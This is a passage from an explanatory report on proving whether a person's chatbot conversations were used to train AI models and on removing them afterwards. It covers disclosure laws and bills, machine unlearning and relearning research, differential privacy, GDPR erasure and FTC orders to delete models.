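OpenAI's privacy objection still has some force. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample was random, that it covered December 2022 to November 2024, and that business, Edu and API customers weren't affected. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations, each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, so somebody with 200 conversations had about an 18% chance that at least one went to the newspapers' lawyers. De-identification would have left any unpublished proof in the sample readable, but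 the publishers complain that OpenAI redacted the logs so heavily that they became "unusable".

The logs record what people typed and what ChatGPT answered, but not which conversations OpenAI trained on, so even a complete set would not settle whether particular data was used in training.

### What disclosure laws reach

Outside a lawsuit, the rules in force give a claimant very little help. The EU's training-content summary and California's AB 2013 both ask only for general descriptions, so a developer can admit to training on user data without telling Berg anything about her own chats. Article 53 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires transparency but does not change the burden of proof, as ActuIA's *Darcos Bill Dismissed in the Assembly* (2026) notes.

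California's AB 412 would have gone much further. Under the June text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026), a copyright owner could have sent a developer the registration numbers of their works, and the developer would have had 30 days to search its datasets and list the works it had used. The search would have had to cover every dataset and record likely to contain exact or substantially similar copies. Each further day without an answer would have counted as a separate violation, with damages of at least $1,000, although an amendment gave developers 30 days' notice to correct violations. The Assembly passed an earlier version by 45 votes to 16, but a committee held the bill back on 13 August 2026, so it did not become law.

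AB 412 covered only material registered with the US Copyright Office, apart from some old sound recordings. Berg's private draft wouldn't have qualified unless she had registered it, which would have meant depositing a copy there.

Under the TRAIN Act, a proposal in the US Congress, a copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on their work could ask a court clerk to subpoena the relevant training records. If the developer didn't comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work.

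A French bill, proposed by Senator Laure Darcos in December 2025, would introduce a presumption without that intermediate step. It would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work once some indication made the use plausible. Its single article begins "Unless proven otherwise", as translated in *Presumption of use, or how to deal with 'unfair use'* (2026), a statement from CEPIC, an association of picture agencies. Dreyfus' *How could the presumption of use of cultural content by AI providers* (2026) explains that the bill creates no new right for authors and changes only the rules of evidence.

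The Conseil d'État, which advises the French government and parliament on draft laws, gave the bill a generally favourable opinion in March 2026, according to *Presumption of AI Use of Protected Works* (Szczepanski, 2026). The Senate adopted the bill unanimously on 8 April, but it then stalled because the National Assembly's group presidents left it off the June agenda. A coalition of 81 cultural and media organisations had called for a debate, according to *A bill in France would force AI firms to prove they didn't* (Music Business Worldwide). *After the Senate, the Darcos AI Bill Faces Its True Test* (Szczepanski, 2026) had predicted trouble in the Assembly from industry pressure and a hesitant government.

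The European Parliament adopted a non-binding report on 10 March 2026 that asks the European Commission for similar changes. Parliament wants payment for past uses of protected works and a licensing market for future ones, according to Osborne Clarke's *Technology, Media and Telecommunications (TMT)* (2026). It also supports presuming that developers used protected works if they fail to meet their transparency duties.

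| Rule or proposal | Position | What a claimant would get | Does it reach private chats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU training-content summary | In force | A general description of sources | Only as a category |
| California AB 2013 | In force | A general description of datasets | Only as a category |
| California AB 412 | Held in committee, August 2026 | A list of the claimant's works found in the data | Only text registered with the Copyright Office |
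| US TRAIN Act | Proposed | A subpoena for training records | Only as copyrighted text |
| French presumption | Passed by the Senate, stalled in the National Assembly | The developer must disprove use | The wording, not the ideas |
| European Parliament report | Non-binding | As in France, if the developer is not transparent | The wording, not the ideas |

The proposals concentrate on published works because publishers, artists and musicians campaigned for them. French copyright protects a text from the moment someone writes it, so the presumption could in principle cover the wording of a draft pasted into a chatbot. For private chats, the GDPR's right of access is more direct, because it lets people ask what personal data a company holds about them and how the company uses it. Berg would first have to rebut the company's argument that the data is anonymous or that it can't tell which records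 are hers.

### Who should have to prove it

The case for putting more of the burden on developers is that they have the evidence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis for the senators voting on the bill, points out that a copyright owner can currently find out whether a particular work was used only by suing, which many artists can't afford. Because US copyright law allows independent creation, the owner also has to show more than similarity to win: that the other side copied the work or had access to it. Someone in Berg's position can show access more easily than an unknown illustrator can, since her export shows that she typed the draft into the company's product.

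The best-known objection is that the required information doesn't exist. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made this its main public argument against the bill in *California's AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible* (Mullin, 2026). In a letter to the state senate, EFF (2026) wrote that nobody can search the Copyright Office's records automatically on a large scale. One registration may cover a whole group of photographs or newspaper issues, and an owner may register a work after the developer has looked. A single website can also hold millions of posts with no sign of who owns them. EFF denied that secrecy keeps people out of court, since copyright owners had already brought more than 100 lawsuits against AI companies and judges had sometimes drawn inferences against the companies where the data was unclear.

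This is a strong argument against making developers list every copyrighted work in advance, which is how EFF's letter described the bill. It is much weaker against the version that reached the Judiciary Committee later in June, under which the owner asks first and supplies the registration numbers. The developer then needs to know only whether a given text is among its billion passages, not who owns each one.

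That version also had a practical flaw. It excused the owner from sending a copy in a form suitable for training, which any readable copy of a text is. A developer might therefore have had to look for an essay it didn't have. An owner could avoid this problem by sending hashes of the essay's overlapping word sequences instead of the text.

Claimants can almost always show that private chats are theirs, because they bring the text and the export shows who typed it. But the dataset or the list of training runs may be missing. A law can require developers to keep both for future models, but it can't recreate missing records for old ones.

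The committee's analysis also quotes a coalition of business groups, which objected that answering requests could expose trade secrets and would burden small companies most. The coalition added that a technical delay could lead to enormous penalties, since 1,000 owners waiting 30 extra days would be entitled to $30 million. Opponents also argued that federal copyright law overrides state rules of this kind. The committee thought the bill probably survived the express ban on state copyright rights, because it neither stopped training nor required payment. But it couldn't predict whether a court would find a conflict with federal law as a whole.

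A presumption of use is a heavier burden than a duty to search, because a developer that can't produce records loses even if it did nothing wrong. The evidence needed to trigger the presumption therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a court accepted a positive membership test with a false positive rate of 5%, and 10,000 authors whose work a developer had never used each ran the test once. About 500 would test positive. A developer with searchable archives could quickly rebut all 500 claims, while one without them would lose 500 cases it should have won. Supporters would reply that the presumption is meant to put companies with poor records at a disadvantage, since under the present rules those companies are harder to sue.

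US courts already have a limited version of this remedy for evidence that a party should have preserved. The publishers want the judge to find that ChatGPT's deleted logs would have shown substantial copying of their articles, and to bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise. A similar rule for training data could require Berg to show that she typed the text before the freeze, from an account whose terms allowed training. The developer would then have to search its records and report what it found. A court would assume that the text was in the data only if the developer refused or had destroyed the records after learning of her claim.

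Such an assumption should cover only whether the data was in the training set, not whether it influenced the model. A developer can disprove inclusion of exact copies with a sorted tree, and of close copies by having an auditor search for them. Disproving influence would require retraining the model, which few companies could do for every user who asked.

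## Removing a contribution from a trained model

Suppose the search succeeds, and the developer confirms that Berg's chat was in the training data of a model it still sells. She asks the developer to remove her work, which could mean any of four things.

| Request | What the developer has to do | Routine? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the stored chat | Erase the record and its copies | Mostly; back-ups, legal holds and de-identified copies cause trouble |
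| Keep it out of the next dataset | Drop matching items before the next freeze date | Yes, if the developer can still find them |
| Stop the model from outputting it | Filter the answers, or train the model to avoid the text | Filters are common but incomplete |
| Undo its effect on the weights | Produce a model that could have existed without the chat | No |

Even the first request is often handled badly. In 2025, 32 European privacy regulators collected answers from 764 organisations about how they delete personal data. According to the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), the regulators rated compliance as average. Some organisations struggled to delete data from back-ups, and others used weak anonymisation instead of deletion, as a developer would if it only cut the link between Berg's chat and her account.

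### Removal and suppression

People call both of the last two requests "unlearning". *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that this has misled researchers and policymakers, because removing data from a model and suppressing its outputs are different goals that need different methods.

Suppression leaves the effect of Berg's chat in the weights. A filter might block her lemma in her own notation while the model still uses it inside longer proofs. The filter also needs to recognise the lemma, so the company may have to keep a copy of what she wants removed.

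Removing a contribution doesn't guarantee that the model will never output something similar. Bogen and colleagues cite CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something close to Mickey Mouse, because he appears in people's own photographs, for example from Disney World. A language model retrained without Berg's chat might still derive her lemma from published papers. A user could also paste the lemma into a prompt, and the model could then work with it as if nothing had been removed.

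They also object that a model can combine patterns from other people's records with details in a prompt and correctly infer a person's health status without having trained on that person's data. Changing a model also doesn't control what people do with its answers. Changes aimed at one fact affect others too, so trying to remove Berg's lemma might make the model worse at vortex sheets in general. Bogen and colleagues doubt that the methods will improve much soon, and want courts and regulators to ask whether a company made reasonable efforts instead of expecting perfect results.

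The argument is strongest for ideas such as "Spiderman", because nobody can list the training items that taught the model about him. Berg's case is easier because her chats are separate items a developer can search for. But someone still has to decide whether the request also covers the chatbot's replies to her, her co-author's copy of the draft, and any synthetic problems a model wrote from her chats.

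### Training again without the chat

A developer can't simply subtract Berg's chat from the weights. Training on the chat changed each weight slightly, and the developer could in principle recompute those changes and reverse them. But it calculated every later change from weights the chat had already altered, so the rest of the training would have gone differently without the chat.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) defines unlearning as successful if training on an item and then unlearning it gives the same distribution of models as never training on it. The definition compares distributions because even two training runs on the same data end with different weights. For the same reason, nobody can confirm a removal just by inspecting the weights, so a user has to rely on evidence of how the developer produced the model.

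Full retraining without the chat meets the definition but requires repeating the whole training run. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer could collect many people's requests and retrain once for all of them. A company that regularly trains new models from scratch comes close to this if it applies deletion requests to each new dataset and retires the old models.

Restarting from the last checkpoint before Berg's chat entered training takes less computing than a full run, because the developer repeats only the later stages. If those stages took 10% of the original computing, removing the chat takes about the same amount. The saving disappears if the developer deleted the checkpoint. It shrinks if the developer has since built newer models by continuing to train the old one, because it must then repeat that training too.

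Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA, a training method that prepares for deletions. The developer splits the data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each. All the models answer every question, and the system combines their answers, for instance by majority vote. Deleting an item then affects only the model trained on its shard.

Suppose training costs $10 million and the developer splits the data into 20 equal shards. Deleting one chat then means retraining one shard, which costs $500,000. The developer can reduce this further by dividing each shard into 50 slices, adding them one at a time during training, and saving the weights before each addition. To delete a chat, it restarts from the save made just before that chat's slice was added. If each stage of training covers all the slices added so far, deleting a chat from a random slice repeats about two-thirds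 of the shard's training on average and costs about $340,000.

These savings shrink quickly as requests accumulate. Twenty requests spread at random would affect about 13 of the 20 shards on average and cost $6.4 million before any saving from slices. Sixty would affect about 19 and cost $9.5 million. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding helps only while there are fewer than about three requests per shard. If the developer scattered Berg's 200 chats at random, her request alone would almost certainly affect all 20 shards. The developer should put all of one user's chats in the same shard, which requires sorting them by account before removing the account numbers.

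The method worked well in experiments on simple tasks. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, it handled eight deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, it handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each model had too little data. Starting every model from one pretrained on other data greatly reduced this loss.

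For a chatbot, that suggests sharding only the user chats and starting each fine-tuning run from the same pretrained checkpoint. The company would still have to run several models to answer each question. Bogen and colleagues note that developers can't apply such methods to models already trained in the ordinary way, so the company also has to plan for this before training.

### Adjusting the finished model

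Most research on language models therefore tries to approximate removal by training the finished model a little more. The developer collects a forget set, such as Berg's chats, and a retain set of material the model should still handle well. One common method, gradient difference, minimises

loss = −L(forget set) + L(retain set)

where L is the usual average of −log p. This makes Berg's text less probable while keeping everything else about as probable as before. Another method trains the model to spread its guesses evenly over all possible next tokens whenever it sees the forget set. A third, RMU, disrupts the model's internal activity on that material.

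All three need far less computing than retraining, but they mostly hide what the model learned. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs almost exactly matched those of the English-only model on both languages. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster, which showed that its weights had kept something from the original Korean training.

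Researchers call this a relearning attack, and it has defeated many unlearning methods. They often test it with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber hazards. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) fine-tuned three unlearned versions of a model with 7 billion weights for 200 steps of eight examples each. It reports that nearly all the biology performance returned and that no method it tested withstood the attack.

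In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), relearning raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the biology and cyber questions by 27 percentage points after unlearning with RMU and by 30 after unlearning with an improved version of RMU. Some other unlearned models seemed to resist relearning only because unlearning had ruined their performance on everything.

Fine-tuning can bring back removed material even if the fine-tuning text doesn't contain it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), examples with the same sentence form as the forgotten ones restored the material even when they were about different people or things, but text about the same subjects in a different form did not. An earlier benchmark concluded that a shared topic mattered most. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that a few forgotten or related examples fully restored the knowledge, while unrelated ones did not. A developer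 could therefore undo a removal by accident in its next routine update. If the developer has saved the change that unlearning made to the weights, it can repair this with little compute, since *Gauss-Newton Unlearning* found that adding that change again after fine-tuning still reduced the unwanted knowledge.

Compression can also reverse unlearning. Developers often quantise a model, which means rounding its weights to fewer possible values so that it needs less memory. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the size of the rounding step as

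Δ = (largest weight − smallest weight) / 2ᴺ

where N is the number of bits per weight. If the weights run from −0.8 to 0.8 and N is 4, then Δ is 0.1. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.33. Both values round to 0.3, so the compressed model is the same as if nobody had unlearned anything. With 8 bits, Δ is about 0.006 and the two values stay apart. Unlearning methods tend to make small changes because large ones damage the model.

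*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested unlearning on models trained on books. After one method, the model kept only 13% of its original knowledge of the material it was meant to forget, but quantisation restored this to about 89%.

Newer methods do better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested its method on models compressed to 4 bits. Compression restored nothing on books, but on news articles it partly weakened the removal, raising the score for verbatim memorisation from 1.1 to 5.8 and the score for knowledge of the content from 19.4 to 28.8. With the method in *RepSelect* (2026), neither compression nor fine-tuning on harmless text raised the probability of the removed answers by more than 0.1 points. Fine-tuning on the removed subject was still the strongest attack.

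*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) comes closest to the standard that Bourtoule and colleagues set, because it compares the result with a model that never trained on the forget set. The researchers removed a tenth of a dataset, fine-tuned the model on a tenth of what they had removed, and measured how much of an answer's opening the model needed before it could complete the rest. Their best variant stayed close to the comparison model throughout. Resisting one kind of attack does not guarantee removal, but this is a large improvement on methods that fail within 200 steps.

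These tests cover whole books or subjects, and a single chat leaves a much fainter trace. A chat may therefore be easier to remove, but it is harder to show that the removal worked, since the model probably couldn't recite the chat in the first place. Berg should at least ask the developer to test the compressed version it runs, and to test it again after each update.

### Students and other descendants

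Lee and colleagues found a more durable approach in the same experiment. They trained a third model from random weights to copy the outputs of the English-only model. This model learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did, because it never had the traces of Korean that the bilingual model kept in its old weights.

The team then replaced the English-only teacher, which a developer normally wouldn't have, with models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. Students distilled from these models relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. How well the students resisted relearning depended on the teacher. One arithmetic experiment aimed to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The teacher made with RMU scored only 62% on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8%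 of multiplication and division problems right. Its students resisted relearning less well than those of a teacher that scored 80% on the skills to keep and 1.3% on the skills to remove.

Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. Each weight w becomes

(1 − α)·w + α·β·noise

and the damaged model then trains to copy the undamaged one. With α = 0 nothing changes, and values closer to 1 erase more of the old weights. Their strongest setting matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data with 60–80% of the computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, which helps a developer that can't find everything it wants removed. For one user's chats, which a developer can often find by searching, saving 20–40% of a full retraining run is not much help. The models in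 these language experiments had 100 million weights, and the team wanted to remove abilities, not the influence of particular documents.

Removing a contribution from a model does not change the datasets or models already derived from it. Suppose a developer trains model A on Berg's chat in January, uses A to generate a synthetic dataset in March, distils A into model B in May, and removes the chat from A in June. If the lemma appeared in A's answers, B may retain it, and the next model trained on the March dataset could learn it again. A model distilled from A after June could avoid learning the lemma.

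A complete removal would therefore have to cover every descendant, including any reward model trained on Berg's ratings. The developer could search the synthetic text for the lemma and drop the matches, but this may miss broader traits. The developer would also have to remove the contribution from B separately. If another company distilled A, the developer has no control over the student.

### A limit set before training

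Differential privacy reduces the need for removal by limiting in advance how much any one item can change a model. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one item. For any set S of possible finished models, the procedure must satisfy

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

Here ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values protecting more, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. Suppose S contains all the models that a membership test would flag as trained on Berg's text. The left side is then the test's true positive rate, and the probability on the right is its false positive rate, so

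true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ

With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.39, so a test with a false positive rate of 0.1% can detect at most 0.74% of the items in the training data, plus δ. This limit holds for every possible test, including future tests and tests that use the model's weights. A positive result can multiply the odds that an item was in the data by at most about 7.4, which would raise a prior probability of 1% to about 7%.

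*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion weights that Google trained entirely under such a limit, with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. At each step, the training program randomly selected about 518,000 text sequences, computed how each would change the weights, and scaled down any change above a fixed size. It then summed the changes and added random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.61 times that fixed size. The noise and the random selection together hide whether any one sequence took part. Large batches make this workable because the same noise has less effect when spread over more text.

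The guarantee here protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or fewer than 800 words, rather than a person. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate item. For k sequences, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε), so the protection weakens quickly if Berg's work fills several of them.

| Sequences containing Berg's work | Most that a test can detect at a 0.1% false positive rate |
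|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74% |
| 2 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 4 or more | No limit |

These are worst cases, and a real test would probably do much worse. But a limit per sequence gives no meaningful guarantee to someone with a year of chats. To protect users, a developer would have to limit the combined effect of everything each person wrote, which reduces accuracy more.

The loss of accuracy is already large. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, VaultGemma scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and 6.0% for the much older GPT-2. *VaultGemma* describes the model's usefulness as similar to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) later scored the factual accuracy of texts written by the same three models. On AI topics, VaultGemma averaged 43.2%,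 between Gemma 3 (51.9%) and GPT-2 (27.7%). On science topics, it scored 39.5%, barely above GPT-2's 39.1%, while Gemma 3 reached 50.4%.

Google's team found no memorisation in VaultGemma when they gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50, allowing small differences. All earlier Gemma models reproduced some of the samples in this test.

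*VaultGemma* warns that private fine-tuning alone can create a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorised personal details in pretraining. This matters less for chats used only in fine-tuning.

Differential privacy limits each training item's influence on a model but doesn't remove it. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that a model that no item influenced would have learned nothing. Whether a strong enough limit makes unlearning unnecessary, as some people argue, is a legal and ethical judgement about how much influence is acceptable.

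### Erasure under the GDPR

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased on any of six grounds. The grounds most relevant to Berg are withdrawn consent, a successful objection to the use of her data, and unlawful use by the company. The right has five exceptions, including legal claims and scientific research that erasure would seriously impair. It clearly covers a stored chat that identifies her, but it is less clear whether it covers the model's weights.

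Bogen and colleagues write that computer scientists often assume the right to erasure covers trained models, although lawyers still dispute this. Under the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models, the answer depends partly on whether the model counts as anonymous. If it doesn't, the right could extend to the weights, though *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models* notes that erasing data from a model may be technically complex.

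The opinion also covers models whose developers used personal data unlawfully. According to Fox Rothschild (2024), a US law firm, regulators may impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the company to erase some people's data, part of the dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself. Deleting the model has to be proportionate, and a regulator should consider whether the company could retrain it instead. Unlawful use of one person's chat would hardly justify deleting a model that millions of people use, but a company that had trained on everybody's chats despite their opt-outs would have a weaker argument against deletion.

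A regulator might also accept suppression. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 judgment in which the EU's highest court required Google to remove links from its search results in the EU without necessarily deleting the underlying information. A filter on a chatbot's answers is roughly equivalent, but it would do little for Berg, who complains that the model learned from her work.

### US orders to delete models

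The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further than European regulators' opinions by requiring companies to destroy models, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The law firm Weil (2021) notes that in an earlier case over children's data, the FTC let Google and YouTube keep the algorithms they had trained on it. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel trace the change in the FTC's practice to a 2019 order requiring Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected without proper notice and consent.

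The best-documented case is Everalbum, which used pictures from its photo storage app, Ever, for face recognition. A 2021 order gave the company 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. The company had 90 days to delete the face data it had made without users' express consent and any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" from users' photos.

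The company, since renamed Paravision, later reported that it had sent the FTC sworn statements confirming all three. Mintz (2024) takes this as evidence that FTC orders do get algorithms destroyed. The company's report doesn't list the models or describe any outside check, however. Paravision also stated in it that the face recognition technology it sells had not been trained on anything from the app, which had closed in September 2020, months before the order. Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* adds that the company claimed to have deleted the data and algorithms before the settlement became final. The order may therefore have cost Paravision little, since it could go on selling its main product.

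Later settlements used similar terms. In 2022 the FTC required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its children's app Kurbo to pay $1.5 million and delete children's data along with any models built from it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that such models weren't the real issue in the case, so there may have been none to delete. The education company Edmodo and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted deletion orders in 2023. Amazon's Ring had to delete algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed, while another Amazon settlement that year required deletion only of children's data, location data and voice recordings, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

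None of these orders concerned a large language model. Read literally, their wording would require a developer to delete a model developed "in part" from a single chat, however small the chat's effect. It might also cover a student model trained on that model's answers, because the chat would have contributed to it indirectly. A court or agency would probably look for a narrower remedy, such as retraining from an earlier checkpoint, if the developer had kept one.

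The dating site OkCupid gave the AI company Clarifai nearly three million user photos in 2014 without telling the users. Clarifai didn't certify that it had deleted the photos until 7 April 2026, after OkCupid settled with the FTC. It later told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. The FTC hadn't accused Clarifai of anything. Clarifai didn't disclose how long it had used the models, and nobody outside the company knows whether other models derived from those models still exist.
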